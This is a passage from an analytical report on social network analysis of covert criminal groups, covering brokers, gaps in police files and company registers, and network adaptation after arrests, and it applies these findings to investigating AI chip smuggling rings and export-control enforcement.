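The trade-off may still be real, but members probably adjust it as their circumstances change. Diviák cites a study of militant British suffragettes by the sociologist Nick Crossley and colleagues, which found that the network became less dense and less centralised as it became more covert. Crossley has since written that early researchers expected secrecy to produce particular structures, but empirical studies have found a variety. *Dynamic Patterns of Terrorist Networks* examines whether the balance shifted as eleven Islamist attack networks developed. Reviewing such work in *The Game is the Game*,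 Catlin, Berlusconi and Lloyd (2025) report that terrorist networks grow denser as they move from planning to attack. Police pressure can also change a network's shape.

This evidence gives little support for a standard profile of a covert network. A program that searched a company register for sparse, spread-out groups, because secretive people supposedly form them, would miss the dense rings. Searching for dense clusters instead would miss the sparse rings and, as with the Indian boards, turn up many family firms.

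### Brokers and bosses

The boss of a criminal network may have few recorded ties. Catlin and colleagues describe research on Italian drug trafficking in which the key players were mostly middle-ranking people who organised the daily work. A study by Francesco Calderoni, cited by Cavallaro and colleagues, found that high-ranking Mafia members ran drug deals indirectly and left the more visible positions to others.

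In *The Structure of Human Trafficking*, the criminologist Paolo Campana examined a large ring that operated between Nigeria and Europe. Catlin and colleagues report that some of its "madams", who exploited the trafficked women, had low degree centrality despite their important role, so an analyst who ranked people by their number of ties would have put them well down the list. Campana could see their importance because the court files also described what people did, and he warned against interpreting centrality scores without such evidence.

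If a supplier in one country and a buyer in another never meet, the broker between them can control the price and the flow of goods, and neither side can easily go around him. He can do this with few direct contacts (low degree) if he sits on many of the paths between other people (high betweenness), a combination criminologists call strategic positioning. Catlin and colleagues also summarise work by several researchers, including David Bright, who has studied an Australian drug syndicate. It suggests that traffickers prefer to deal directly with a few well-connected, trustworthy associates and to reach everyone else through them.

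Diviák found some statistical support for brokers in profit-seeking networks. He used a model that estimates which small patterns of ties occur more often than expected, given the other patterns in the network. In both kinds of network, two contacts of the same person tended to know each other. Only the profit-seeking networks also had more open paths than expected, in which one person connects two people who have no tie to each other. The model fitted several of the networks poorly, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

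A person's position in a case file can also be a misleading guide to their importance. Police hear most from the people who use the phone most, and a cautious boss may hardly use it. A middleman can seem central partly because he was easier to record. He is still the person to find if investigators want to trace goods, because he knows both the supplier and the buyer, but they may need other evidence to learn who gave the orders.

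Roles can also change during an investigation. Catlin and colleagues studied two years of ties in an Italian network that smuggled cocaine and hashish. They scored each person by counting direct ties and giving less weight to indirect ones. By recalculating the scores as ties changed, they could separate people who stayed central throughout from those who were important for a limited time. A single diagram of all two years' ties would tend to mix the two groups. In such a diagram of a chip ring, a freight agent who handled one huge shipment could look as important as the person who arranged every order.

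### Family, school and trust

Criminals cannot sue a partner who cheats them, and a partner who talks to the police can send them to prison, so they like to work with people they already know well. Krebs found that many of the 9/11 hijackers were old school friends, some had lived together for years, and others were relatives. Cavallaro and colleagues note that criminal ties often begin as family, friendship or affection.

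Kinship helps because relatives know a good deal about each other's character and can put pressure on one another through the rest of the family. Two cousins can also go a year without a phone call and still trust each other, so their relationship may leave no trace in the records police collect. Krebs described the hijackers' ties of trust as "mostly invisible" while they were in the United States. Intelligence from Germany and elsewhere revealed how dense those ties were, but only after the attack.

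One of the Spanish drug networks in Diviák's collection was a family business, but Campana found that the Nigerian ring did not appear to follow family or ethnic lines. Its members mostly worked as independent contractors, each with a fairly clear role. He argued that this helped the ring grow. Supervising employees is expensive in an illegal trade, and a trafficker who pays a contractor to handle a stage of the journey doesn't have to supervise it.

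The prosecuted chip rings look more like Campana's case so far, since prosecutors have mostly described business partners, colleagues and hired help. Former employers and shared workplaces may therefore be worth searching as well as surnames, although company registers rarely list ordinary employees.

### What carries over to chip rings

Chip rings also pursue profit and move goods across borders, and they need brokers who know both the suppliers and the Chinese buyers. The biggest difference is that a chip ring has to buy, directly or through resellers, from companies that send invoices, ask for the end user's name and file export papers, while a heroin dealer buys from other criminals, who have good reason to keep nothing in writing. The hijackers kept contact with outsiders to a minimum, but somebody in a chip ring has to answer the seller's emails. Part of the ring therefore appears in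 written records from its first order, under a real or invented name.

Such a ring can also be very small. It can place a single order worth more than $100 million, so it doesn't need a large sales force. ALX had only three people, so there is little need to rank them by betweenness, which can help with a larger group such as the 38-person New York heroin network.

Chip rings may not be in the hurry that Morselli and his co-authors attributed to people who seek profit. The Thai buyer in the English case had paid millions of dollars and was still waiting for its servers three months after the order. Someone with that much money at stake has good reason to be patient and discreet. Diviák makes a similar point about bank robbers who plan for a long time and might give up quick profits for safety. If Krebs was right that covert networks are most exposed when they are active, the weeks around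 an order are probably the best time to look for new contacts among a buyer's associates.

The most serious limit on applying these findings to chip diversion is that a tie means something different in company registers. In most of these studies, it means that two people talked, met or worked together. In a register, it means that both names appear on the same company's papers. Directors of the same company may sign once a year and hardly know each other, and partners who speak every day may never share a company.

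Breuer (2025), in *Investigating the Internal Structure of Mafias Using Open-Source Intelligence*, measured how far the people listed in the business register for a mafia group's companies overlap with those named in the police file. The file was the detention order from Operation Stige, an Italian investigation of an 'Ndrangheta group that led to 169 arrests in January 2018. The group had founded or infiltrated companies in many industries, and the order described both its official posts and its hidden stakes. Breuer listed 165 companies from the order, found 132 of them in the Italian business register, and added three that the police had not mentioned.

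| What the police file recorded | People who also appeared in the register | Linked pairs who also shared a company in the register | Ten people with the most ties: how many appeared in the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared involvement in a company, official or hidden | 74% | 73% | 8 |
| Phone calls and meetings | 43% | 24% | 3 |

The percentages for pairs count only people who appeared in both sources. Seven of the ten people with the most recorded calls and meetings were not in the register, and none of the other three was among the ten best-connected people there. Only one of the ten people with the highest betweenness in the calls and meetings was in the register, so an investigator searching it for the group's brokers would have missed nearly all of them.

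Hidden owners caused much of the trouble, because the register couldn't show that a mafioso had funded a company in somebody else's name. It also didn't distinguish criminals from their lawful partners. Of the 291 people Breuer found there, about 110 were missing from the police file's account of who was involved in the companies. Some may not have known about the infiltration.

The register was better than the police file in other ways. The two disagreed about who held official posts in 17 companies, usually because the police had missed someone's position in a second company. The register also gave the dates when people joined and left. It matched the police file's company network fairly well on small-scale patterns, such as how many contacts a typical person had and how closely those contacts were connected. A researcher could use it to study how such groups usually organise their businesses,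 but that is different from identifying the organiser of one group. Breuer concluded that register networks should not serve as evidence, but might help police decide early on whom to watch.

His method would probably work less well on chip rings than his results suggest. He took his list of companies from the police, so he never had to find the group among all the companies in Italy. The mafiosi he studied also ran many companies, some for years, and often put their own names on the papers. A front company set up for one order has fewer people and less history. On the other hand, a chip ring needs at least one company to do the buying, so investigators have a starting point that they may lack in a drug case.

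If chip rings work as Campana's traffickers did, with independent contractors at each stage, the buyer, warehouse, relabelling firm and freight agent could each have their own company and director. A register search would then find no shared directors linking them, much as it would find none linking Gong and Yuan without the logistics company that allegedly connected them.

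## How missing and false data change the picture

Malcolm Sparrow explained in *The application of network analysis to criminal intelligence* (1991) why investigators should expect gaps like the one between Gong and Yuan. He wrote that criminal network data are incomplete, have unclear boundaries and keep changing, while social scientists had designed most of the available methods for small, unchanging groups studied after the fact.

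The boundaries of a criminal network are unclear because criminals also deal with people outside their group, many of them innocent. In Project Caviar, an investigation of drug importers in Montreal between 1994 and 1996, 318 people turned up in the surveillance records. Researchers dropped 208 of them, including relatives and honest businesspeople, because they had no clear part in the trafficking (Ficara, Cavallaro and colleagues, 2021, *Criminal Networks Analysis in Missing Data scenarios through Graph Distances*). A looser rule would have produced a larger network and different scores for the 110 who remained. *Using social network analysis to study crime* (Bright, Brewer and Morselli, 2021) reviewed 72 studies based on police and court records and found that the contents of the files often determined where the network ended.

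Ties also strengthen and fade. Every call or payment has a date, as Sparrow pointed out, but a chart that shows each relationship as either present or absent omits the timing.

### Why police files miss some people more than others

Sparrow warned that the gaps in a police file would be "anything but random", because they depend on the investigators' methods and assumptions. An analyst therefore can't treat the file as a random sample of the network. Training manuals at the FBI and London's Metropolitan Police taught analysts to count each person's known associates and put whoever had the most at the centre of the chart. Sparrow objected that this picks out the person the police know most about. They may then watch him more closely and record more of his contacts, which raises his count further.

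Much of the research has this problem too. About four in five of the studies that Bright and colleagues reviewed relied mainly on centrality scores, and 46 of the 72 reported trouble with missing data. They suggest comparing the scores of an investigation's seeds with everyone else's. If the seeds score far higher, the ranking may mostly reflect where the police looked. A chart of chip diversion drawn from press reports would be biased towards Megaspeed in the same way, because journalists have studied it more closely than any other buyer.

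The courts filter the data further. *Do all the pieces matter?* (Berlusconi, 2012) follows one Italian case, Operation Oversize, from the wiretaps to the verdict. The police investigated an 'Ndrangheta group, mainly for drug trafficking, and transcribed 933 conversations. The arrest warrant included only some of this material, and the judgment included even less. Ficara and colleagues give the size of the network in each document.

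| Document | People with at least one tie | Ties | Most ties held by one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretap records | 182 | 247 | 32 |
| Arrest warrant | 146 | 189 | 29 |
| Judgment | 89 | 113 | 13 |

A researcher who had only the judgment would have missed more than half of the people. Most of those missing are on the edge of the network, such as people whom the police overheard but never charged. Berlusconi concluded that warrants and judgments can still identify the key players. That is encouraging for link analysis, but the comparison only tests whether court documents include the people the police had already found. If the police never tapped an organiser's phone, he would be missing from all three documents.

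### When a fifth of the people are missing

To measure the effect of missing and false data, researchers take a network they treat as complete, remove or falsify some of its data and see what changes. Yeung and colleagues used the four networks whose structures they had compared: the London gang (54 people), the 'Ndrangheta group (139), the New York cocaine ring (28) and the Madrid bombers (17). They ranked the members in nine ways, including by degree, by betweenness and with a machine-learning program trained to find key people. Each ranking represents a list of whom the police should arrest first.

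They then removed people in ranked order and, after each removal, recorded the size of the largest connected group, meaning the largest set of people who could all still reach one another through ties. They plotted this size against the share of people removed. With a good ranking, the line drops sharply after few removals. The area under the line gives a score between 0 and 1, and a lower score means the network fell apart sooner. If each arrest removed one person and disconnected no one else, the score would be about 0.5. With complete data, the average score was 0.108 for the New York ring, which depended on a few well-connected people, and 0.332 for the 'Ndrangheta group.

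Yeung and colleagues then hid a random share of the people and repeated the exercise 1,000 times for each ranking method and each level of missing data. The scores worsened almost linearly as more people were hidden, and they concluded that even 20 per cent missing data can severely weaken the leading methods. For the 'Ndrangheta group, their regression implies that hiding a fifth of the members would raise the score by about 0.14, to roughly 0.47. At that level, arresting the top-ranked people does little more than shrink the group by one person per arrest.

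Part of this loss occurs because police can't arrest people they have never heard of, so those people stay in place however well the method ranks the others. The same regression gives a score near 1 when everybody is hidden, as expected if nobody were arrested. The 20 per cent result therefore reflects both a worse ranking and a shorter list of possible targets, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

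Wrong ties did less harm. When the team kept everyone in the data but added, deleted or redirected one tie per person, the scores barely changed. With two altered ties per person, the New York ring's score rose by about 0.06 and the London gang's by less than 0.01. Members of the ring averaged fewer than three ties each, against almost twelve in the gang, so altering two ties per person changed most of the ring's network but little of the gang's.

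The finding on false ties is less reassuring than it sounds for people who screen companies, because the score does not penalize arresting the wrong person. A false tie may leave a network just as easy to break up but still move an innocent director to the top of the list.

### When only ties are missing

Catlin and colleagues reached a more reassuring result with the Italian drug network they had followed for two years, which came from an investigation called Operation Cicala and has 128 people and 280 ties. They accepted every recorded tie as fact and asked what would change if the police had missed others. Of the 8,128 possible pairs of people, 7,848 had no recorded tie. The team gave each of these pairs some probability of a hidden tie, recalculated everyone's score, and compared the new ranking with the old one, giving more weight to changes near the top.

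The ranking based on the whole two years was fairly stable until about 20 per cent of the network had changed, but the team published charts only for its other ranking, which follows people over time. That ranking was less certain, especially for the third or so of members the police had not put under surveillance.

The two results are compatible because the teams changed the data in different ways and measured different outcomes. Yeung and colleagues hid people from the police, and found that hiding 20 per cent severely damaged the police's ability to break up the network. Catlin and colleagues kept everybody but added ties, and found that the same people stayed at the top of the ranking up to about 20 per cent. An analyst could therefore rank four-fifths of a ring correctly and still be unable to dismantle it, if the missing fifth holds it together.

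The design of the Italian test also makes a stable ranking likely. If every unrecorded pair has the same probability *p* of a hidden tie, someone with *d* recorded ties out of a possible 127 has an expected total of *d* + *p*(127 − *d*). When *p* is 0.2, the best-connected person's 29 ties become about 49, and another person's 10 become about 33. The gap narrows, but the expected totals stay in the same order as long as *p* is below 1. The study's scores also include indirect ties, but each extra step counts for only a hundredth as much, so the scores behave in nearly the same way.

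The order can change if some people are more likely than others to have hidden ties. When Catlin and colleagues assumed that hidden ties were more likely among people the police had not watched, the time-based rankings changed sharply. This is the more realistic assumption, because police usually know less about the contacts of people whose phones they never tapped. The team did not add missing people, since too little is known about who they might be.

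Ficara and colleagues compared the effects of missing ties and missing people in nine networks, including Sicilian clans, a Stockholm street gang, the Montreal importers and a group of kidnappers in the Philippines. In one test they deleted ties at random, and in the other they cut off randomly chosen people from all their contacts. They repeated each test 100 times and rated how closely the damaged network resembled the original, with 1 meaning identical.

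The similarity stayed at 0.8 or above with 2 per cent of ties missing and was still about 0.7 with 10 per cent missing. But it fell to about 0.2 with 2 per cent of the people cut off.

The number of lost ties cannot explain the difference. Every tie has two ends, so cutting off 2 per cent of the people at random removes only about 4 per cent of the ties. The similarity measure depends on how strongly each pair of people is connected, directly or through others, so it drops steeply when someone loses all their contacts at once. Some of the difference may therefore come from the choice of measure, and a similarity of 0.2 does not mean that police would have picked the wrong ringleader.

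### Offenders known only by their DNA

In all three experiments, the researchers had to treat a police file as the complete network because nobody had a list of the people missing from it. De Moor (2018), in *Forensic DNA databases as data sources for criminological research*, found a way to detect some of these missing people. Belgium's national database includes DNA that police collected at crime scenes, even when they have no suspect. Matching traces can show that the same unidentified person was at two burglaries, and different traces from one burglary can show that two people unknown to the police committed it together.

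De Moor combined these traces with police records of violent thefts, aggravated burglaries, killings and sexual offences, and looked at people who had offended repeatedly and with others. The police records alone produced 30 networks of linked crimes. Adding the DNA traces produced 108, covering 654 crimes and 372 offenders, 270 of them unidentified. Only ten of the 108 contained exactly the same crimes as in the police records. The share of unidentified offenders depends on which crimes leave usable DNA, so it may not hold for organised crime in general.

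De Moor, Vandeviver and Vander Beken (2020), in *Assessing the missing data problem in criminal network analysis*, used offenders rather than crimes as the nodes. Networks that included the unidentified offenders were larger and had a different structure. According to De Moor, the unidentified offenders were more peripheral than the known ones, which fits Berlusconi's finding that the people missing from court files are mostly peripheral. But DNA reveals only who was at the scene, so the method can also miss an organiser who planned the burglaries from home.

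The nearest equivalent for chips is a server found far from its first recorded destination, like Gigabyte's in Shanghai.

### Members who hide their importance

Members of a network can also spoil the data on purpose. Bright and colleagues list aliases, false details given to the police and wiped hard drives among the causes of bad data. An alias splits one person's ties between two names, so each name looks less important than the person is, and the network looks larger than it is.

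Sparrow suggested finding aliases by looking for two names that share many contacts but never contact each other. This could help link a front company to the one that replaces it, since the two may use the same freight agent and mobile number without any recorded tie between them. In a company register, though, clients of the same formation agent would also match, so the test is useful only if few other companies share those contacts.

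Members can also make a leader look less important without hiding anyone. Centrality scores depend on the pattern of ties, so members can rearrange a leader's contacts to lower his score while he keeps much of his influence. Yeung and colleagues simulated this kind of concealment on their networks. It made the rankings much less effective for breaking up the two centralised networks, the New York ring and the Madrid bombers, but made almost no difference for the two decentralised ones.

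The simulation assumes that members cooperate and that their rearranged contacts work as well as the old ones, which may not hold in a group with little trust. Even so, its results make low scores hard to rely on. A high score at least shows that a person has many recorded contacts or connects others, though possibly for innocent reasons. A low score can mean that a person is unimportant, that the police never listened in on him, or that he took care to look unimportant.

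### The missing part of a company register

An organiser who works through companies can hide more easily, without changing whom he talks to. If a relative or a paid nominee signs the papers, the organiser and all his ties disappear from the register. The simulations suggest that missing people do more damage than missing ties, and registers miss many people. The register in Breuer's study lacked 57 per cent of the people in the police record of calls and meetings, nearly three times the level at which Yeung and colleagues found severe damage.

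The pattern of gaps is also less favourable in company registers than in court files, because the organiser has the strongest reason to stay off a register. Berlusconi's reassuring conclusion about key players therefore doesn't apply to company records.

The invented six-node network, in which businessman E connects a group of Singapore companies to F, a trading company in Shenzhen, shows how the two kinds of gap differ. If any one of its eight ties is missing, the diagram still contains a path from the Singapore office to Shenzhen in seven of the eight cases. But E, the leading broker, has the highest betweenness on his own in only two cases, shares first place in one and loses it in the other five. Rankings change easily in a network this small, and the prosecuted chip rings were often smaller.

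Now suppose that all eight ties are on record but E has asked his cousin to take his place on the Singapore papers. The cousin has no registered connection to Shenzhen or to E. An analyst who started with company B would find an ordinary group of Singapore companies, with no sign that anything was missing.

How much this matters depends on the task. Someone searching a whole register for an unknown ring would have no reason to examine these companies. Someone extending a known ring from company B would reach the cousin and get stuck, unless a phone number, payment or email led to E. Prosecutors don't need the missing name to prove where a chip went, but they may need it if the case depends on who owned the buyer, as it might with Megaspeed.

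Analysts can at least test how much a conclusion depends on gaps in the data by deleting ties and people one at a time, as in the six-node example, and checking whether the same company or broker still stands out. They can also add an unnamed node for the undisclosed owner of a shareholder in the British Virgin Islands, so that readers know the owner exists.

Bright and colleagues recommend checking one source against another, but note that researchers don't yet know how much a third or fourth source adds. For investigations of chip buyers, the kind of source probably matters more than the number. Two commercial databases that copy the same register will have the same gaps. Customs entries, freight bookings and bank payments can also contain false names, but a ring has to falsify each of them separately, since changing the director on a company's papers does not change the payment records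 for the servers.

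## What networks do after arrests and sanctions

Even a complete and accurate network diagram goes out of date. When police arrest a member of a ring, or BIS puts one of its companies on the Entity List, the remaining members have good reason to find new partners, set up new companies and reroute their goods. Police rarely keep collecting evidence on a network after removing a central figure, so researchers seldom see what happens next. Researchers rely instead on a few unusual investigations, each recording what one group did, and on computer simulations of what a group would do if its members followed the modeller's rules.

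### Eleven seizures and no arrests

During Project Caviar, police in Montreal seized eleven drug consignments over two years but arrested nobody until the end. Morselli and Petit (2007), in *Law enforcement disruption of a drug importation network*, used intercepted conversations to follow the smugglers as the losses mounted. The network became less centralised under this pressure, and the people in critical positions changed.

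The documentation of the *Caviar* dataset counts the people in the network in each of the investigation's eleven phases. The count rose from 15 in the first phase to 33 in the third and 41 in the last, although the network had lost eleven loads. Some of the people added may have already been in the network, since the police learned of new people by listening to those they already knew about.

A diagram of the network would also have gone out of date quickly. The full network has 110 people, but no more than 42 were active in any phase, so a chart of all 110 shows a group that never existed at one time. Participants appear 357 times across the eleven phases, an average of just over three phases each. A chart drawn in the first phase would have included about one in seven of the people who eventually took part.

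Morselli and Petit suggested that the network's flexibility, which researchers usually regard as a strength of criminal networks, may have made its eventual collapse worse under such close surveillance. One plausible reason is that members had to discuss each new arrangement while the police were listening. The case can't show how a group replaces its members, because the seizures cost this network money but removed no one from it.

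### One arrest in the middle of a case

Berlusconi (2021) also studied Operation Cicala, the Italian drug investigation that Catlin and colleagues used to test missing ties. *Come at the king, you best not miss* compares the network before and after police arrested its most important trafficker, whom she calls N3, in June 2009. This unplanned test arose because two anti-mafia offices, in Reggio Calabria and Trento, were watching N3 at the same time. Trento decided to close its case, while Reggio Calabria went on listening to the others for another year.

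N3 had the most ties in the network and the highest betweenness. He connected suppliers in Spain with wholesale dealers in Italy, and drivers for his transport company hid the drugs among lawful goods. This made him a good choice for arrest, if arresting one broker can stop a ring.

| | Before the arrest (217 days) | First period afterwards (197 days) | Second period afterwards (197 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
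| People | 63 | 68 | 55 |
| Ties | 146 | 110 | 91 |
| Average ties per person | 4.63 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Most ties held by one person | 26 | 19 | 18 |
| Degree centralisation | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Drug consignments | 10 | 1 | 3 |

Degree centralisation here runs from 0, when everyone has the same number of ties, to 1, when every tie goes through one person. Centralisation fell after the arrest, as it had in Montreal. The number of people hardly changed at first, but the group managed only one import, of 6.8 kilos of cocaine, in more than six months, down from ten consignments in the previous seven months.

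The network then partly recovered, with two loads of cocaine and 61 kilos of hashish between March and June 2010. It had lost a group of Romanian suppliers and the use of N3's lorries, but it kept other contacts in Spain and switched to cars. Police arrested most of the members in July 2010, so nobody knows whether output would have returned to its old level.

The network stayed about the same size, but many of its members changed. Only 27 of the original 63 people remained after N3's arrest, and 41 of the 68 people then in the network were new. Berlusconi's overlap figures imply that 37 of the original 146 ties survived, or about a quarter. Turnover was about as high between the second and third periods, when 25 of 68 people and about 27 of 110 ties carried over. N3 was arrested between the first two periods, so much of the turnover was probably normal for this network and not a response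 to losing him.

Other changes are also hard to attribute to the arrest alone. The number of calls began to fall in May 2009, a month before the arrest. Police had already seized half of the first ten consignments, and the group responded to the losses by looking for new buyers who would put up money. There is no similar network without an arrest to compare this one with.

A group that talks less on the phone can also look smaller than it is. Berlusconi found that members rarely mentioned a call that the police had not already intercepted, which is some evidence that the police missed few calls, but she does not rule out that some new members escaped notice.

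Her statistical models are weaker evidence than her counts. She suggests that high-ranking members stepped back after the arrest, because their extra tendency to form ties was statistically significant only before it. But the estimates are 0.51 before and 0.40 after, with standard errors of about 0.2, so they are consistent with no change. The transcripts better support the idea that some members became more careful. One trafficker from N3's 'Ndrangheta family stopped contacting some of his buyers in Calabria directly and passed messages through another man who lived there.

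The results for family ties are much clearer. The models estimate the odds that two people worked together, given the rest of the network. Being related multiplied those odds by about 13 before the arrest, 7 in the first period after it and 28 in the second. Kinship mattered in all three periods, but the margins of error are too wide to show that it became more important. Belonging to the same criminal organisation multiplied the odds by only about 3 to 4.

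### Who takes over

Catlin and colleagues followed individuals through the same files. N3's wife and two sons had taken part in the business but became less prominent once he was gone. From October 2009, the nephew of another leading trafficker became more involved and began carrying messages between his uncle and a third man. Sixteen people stayed fairly central throughout, and only four of them had high status in the organisation.

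A killing provides an even clearer case of succession. *FREIDA* (2023), a framework for building simulations from expert knowledge, includes the case file of a cocaine network with about 30 core members and a route through the port of Rotterdam. After the leader was murdered, his brother, who already had the same knowledge and contacts, succeeded him almost immediately. The group sent a cousin to South America to take over the contacts there, while the man who handled the money fled abroad. An investigator who knew the family could have guessed where to look next. Unlike a murdered leader, an arrested one can also give investigators information.

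In *Dynamics and disruption* (2022), Diviák, van Nassau and colleagues studied two Dutch jihadi networks, of 57 and 26 people, before and after police intervened. The researchers expected members to put security first and stay as hidden as they could. Catlin and colleagues list the study among those that found high turnover, especially in the lower ranks. The jihadi groups were probably still more stable than the Italian traffickers Berlusconi studied. The type of statistical model used on the jihadi groups works only if enough members stay from one period to the next, and Berlusconi couldn't use it because her traffickers came and went too often.

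Minor figures can also become important later. In the Italian case, Catlin and colleagues found a group of people, mostly buyers, who mattered little at first but became more prominent for a time after N3's arrest and several seizures. An analyst who deletes minor figures from a chart after an arrest may be removing people who are about to become more prominent.

None of this shows what happens to supply. Dandurand (2021), in *Law Enforcement Strategies to Disrupt Illicit Drug Markets*, concluded that attempts to disrupt drug markets tend to have very limited effects on availability, none of which seem to last. Giommoni, in *Interdicting International Drug Trafficking*, cites interviews with high-level informants of the US Drug Enforcement Administration, who said the effects were only temporary because traffickers changed their methods, places or timing. This is compatible with the collapse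 in Italy, because an arrest can ruin one group while its customers buy from somebody else.

### What the simulations assume about replacement

Modellers can simulate the same arrest thousands of times under different conditions, but the results depend heavily on their assumptions about whether and how the network replaces the arrested person.

Cavallaro and colleagues found that removing the 5 per cent of members with the highest betweenness from two Sicilian networks cut connectivity by 70 per cent. They treated the networks as fixed and did not study how members might reorganise, so the figure covers only the damage immediately after the arrests.

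*Criminal network vulnerabilities and adaptations* (2017), co-written by David Bright, compared five ways of choosing whom to arrest with random arrests, both when the networks adapted and when they did not. Three chose people by their position in the network, and two by what they had, either money or the chemicals needed to make drugs. Choosing people by betweenness broke up the networks in the fewest steps.

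*The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption* (Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot, 2014) combined a simulation with police intelligence on Dutch cannabis growing. The model, which lets the network recruit from a larger pool of criminals, predicted that the network would put more weight on efficiency after police intervened. The traffickers Berlusconi studied seemed to do the opposite. She suggests that such simulations may underestimate how hard it is to trust a recruit from outside a small circle of associates. The traffickers also had to find people with particular resources and a new way to bring drugs from Spain, which takes time.

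Scott Duxbury and Dana Haynie's *Criminal network security* uses simulations to compare how long different kinds of criminal organisation take to recover from disruption. Manzi and Calderoni object that its stylised network types and generic rules for adaptation may hide differences among real groups. In 2020, Duxbury and Haynie simulated police action against a darknet drug market, an online marketplace that hides its users' identities. Catlin and colleagues cite that work as evidence that drug networks decentralise when police target them, and that a few well-chosen, well-timed arrests can do a lot of damage. Buyers on such a market routinely deal with strangers, so replacing an arrested seller is probably easier there than replacing N3 was.

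Manzi and Calderoni modelled a drug organisation in much more detail, based on an investigation of a Camorra group in Naples. In their simulation, members buy, package and sell drugs over five years while the group recruits and police arrest several people at a time. Groups that put efficiency first did better when arrests were light, while those that put secrecy first survived better when arrests were heavier and came later. This could explain part of the disagreement between Duijn's team and Berlusconi, since the better response to one arrest depends on how many more are coming.

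Two further models suggest that a failed crackdown can backfire. The University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025) describes a model in which each person weighs the gains from working with others against the risk of detection. Under pressure, the network splits into smaller, more specialised groups that are harder to detect and sometimes more active for a time. The researchers found the same pattern in Dutch police intelligence. Diviák's *Structural resilience and recovery of a criminal network after disruption* (2024) bases its model on a real street gang and finds that recovery may make a network more cohesive.

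| Simulation | What happens to an arrested person's place | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Cavallaro and colleagues | It stays empty | Removing 5% of members cuts connectivity by 70% |
| Duijn and colleagues | Somebody from a larger criminal pool can fill it | The network puts more weight on efficiency |
| Manzi and Calderoni | The group recruits according to its own style | The best style depends on how heavy the arrests are |
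| University of Amsterdam | Those who remain reconsider whom to work with | Smaller groups that police find harder to see |
| Diviák | The gang rebuilds its ties by simple rules | The network may become more cohesive |

None of these simulations concerns companies or export licences, so they can only suggest what to look for in a chip ring. It is probably most useful to ask which roles are hard to fill. Anyone can form a new front company in a few days. A willing executive at a server builder, of the kind prosecutors say they found at Super Micro, is much harder to find, so the assumption that nobody replaces a removed member may be nearly true for that role. American police usually cannot arrest the Chinese customers, so demand stays the same.

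### When the company is blacklisted

When someone in a network is arrested, their companies remain in place, and the people behind a company restricted by the Entity List are free to start another.

The Chinese server maker Sugon is a well-known example. The New York Times reported in 2024 that after the United States listed Sugon in 2019, some of its former executives founded another server maker, Nettrix. BIS listed Nettrix too in March 2025, more than five years after Sugon. Nettrix was a real manufacturer, not a front company, and a new company isn't diverting goods if it may lawfully receive them. For enforcement, though, the first listing no longer covered people who knew the business and its suppliers.

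A search for shared directors can easily miss a successor company if its executives resigned from the old company before joining the new one. They never sit on both boards at once, so an analyst needs past filings or career histories to see the connection.

Hong Kong companies that shipped electronics to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine were easy to replace, so in June 2024 BIS put eight Hong Kong addresses on the Entity List without naming the companies there. The licence requirement then applied to any company using one of those addresses, including new ones. The rule is a form of link analysis, with a shared address as the link. It catches a ring that changes its company name but keeps its office. However, it also covers lawful companies that use the same formation agent's address, and it stops working once the ring moves to another address.

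The chip cases contain one replacement of this kind, although it was prompted by a failed sale rather than a listing. After his first Thai order collapsed, Tommy Shad English allegedly tried again in the name of another Thai company. A seller would have recognised him if it had kept the names of the people on the emails, instead of having to start its checks again because it had recorded only company names.

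Megaspeed may provide a better test. BIS listed it and six other companies only on 23 November 2026, so it is too early to tell whether anyone will replace them. The most informative sign of replacement would be a new importer that uses Megaspeed's suppliers, data centre space or staff. A new company with the same company secretary would be a much weaker sign.

### Have chip rings changed their routes?

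Prosecutions can't yet show how networks respond to arrests and sanctions, because charges come long after the conduct they describe. The first large group of American arrests came between August and November 2025, but the published charges mostly describe earlier conduct. Greg Lui was arrested in October 2026 over exports from 2023 and 2024. If a ring changed its route in response to the 2025 arrests, prosecutors might not describe the new route until 2027 or 2028.

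The alleged Super Micro ring provides little evidence about whether arrests deter further shipments. Ting-Wei Sun and others were allegedly swapping serial-number stickers in December 2025, after several arrests in other cases had become public. The swapping was meant to hide what had happened to earlier shipments, which people have even more reason to do when others are being caught.

The cases do not show a clear change in the types of front company either. They include small American companies, a relabelling operation in American warehouses and a large buyer in Southeast Asia. Hao Global was exporting chips with false papers in the same months of 2024 and 2025 when Company-1 was buying servers, so the dates do not suggest that rings moved from tiny exporters to respectable data centre companies as enforcement improved.

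Epoch AI, which has the best estimates of the total, put smuggling at 169,000 chips in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025. The estimates rose more in computing power, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, because newer and faster chips made up more of the trade. The ranges for the number of chips overlap (66,000 to 440,000 in 2024 and 110,000 to 751,000 in 2025), so it is not certain that smuggling increased.

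Epoch AI attributes part of the increase to changes in the rules. In April 2025 the United States began to require a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier controls. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between April and July. The United States lifted the restriction in July, and demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall. China then restricted H20 imports, and it is unclear whether the black market recovered.

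Epoch AI also thinks the recent disruption of several large operations may reduce the flow. That is a reasonable guess, but its estimates can't be used to test it. They stop at the end of 2025, before the Super Micro charges. The model divides that year into periods before, during and after the H20 restriction but has no term for arrests, so a change in its quarterly figures for 2025 could not be evidence that arrests worked.

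Prices would help to separate the two effects, since either one should reduce the number of chips smuggled. If an arrest removes a large supplier and nothing else changes, the price of smuggled chips should rise. If a rule instead lets Chinese companies buy similar chips legally, fewer buyers need a smuggler and the price should fall. The comparison would have to use the same model of chip throughout, since prices also fall when a better chip comes out.

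The published prices are too sparse for this, but they show why replacements are likely. In one case on Epoch AI's list, chips that cost about $50 million from the manufacturer sold for about $103 million, a markup of roughly 106 per cent before the smugglers' costs. In another, chips that cost about $180 million sold for about $230 million, a markup of roughly 28 per cent. As long as buyers pay that much extra, a new supplier will have customers after another is arrested.

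Seizure data can distort a map of routes, a problem drug researchers know well. Many of these researchers assume that the traffic on each route into a country is proportional to the amount that police seize there. A country that inspects more containers then seems to attract more cocaine, and a route without seizures seems to carry none. If seizures rise in one port after a crackdown in another, the traffickers may have moved, or inspectors at the second port may just have started looking for drugs.

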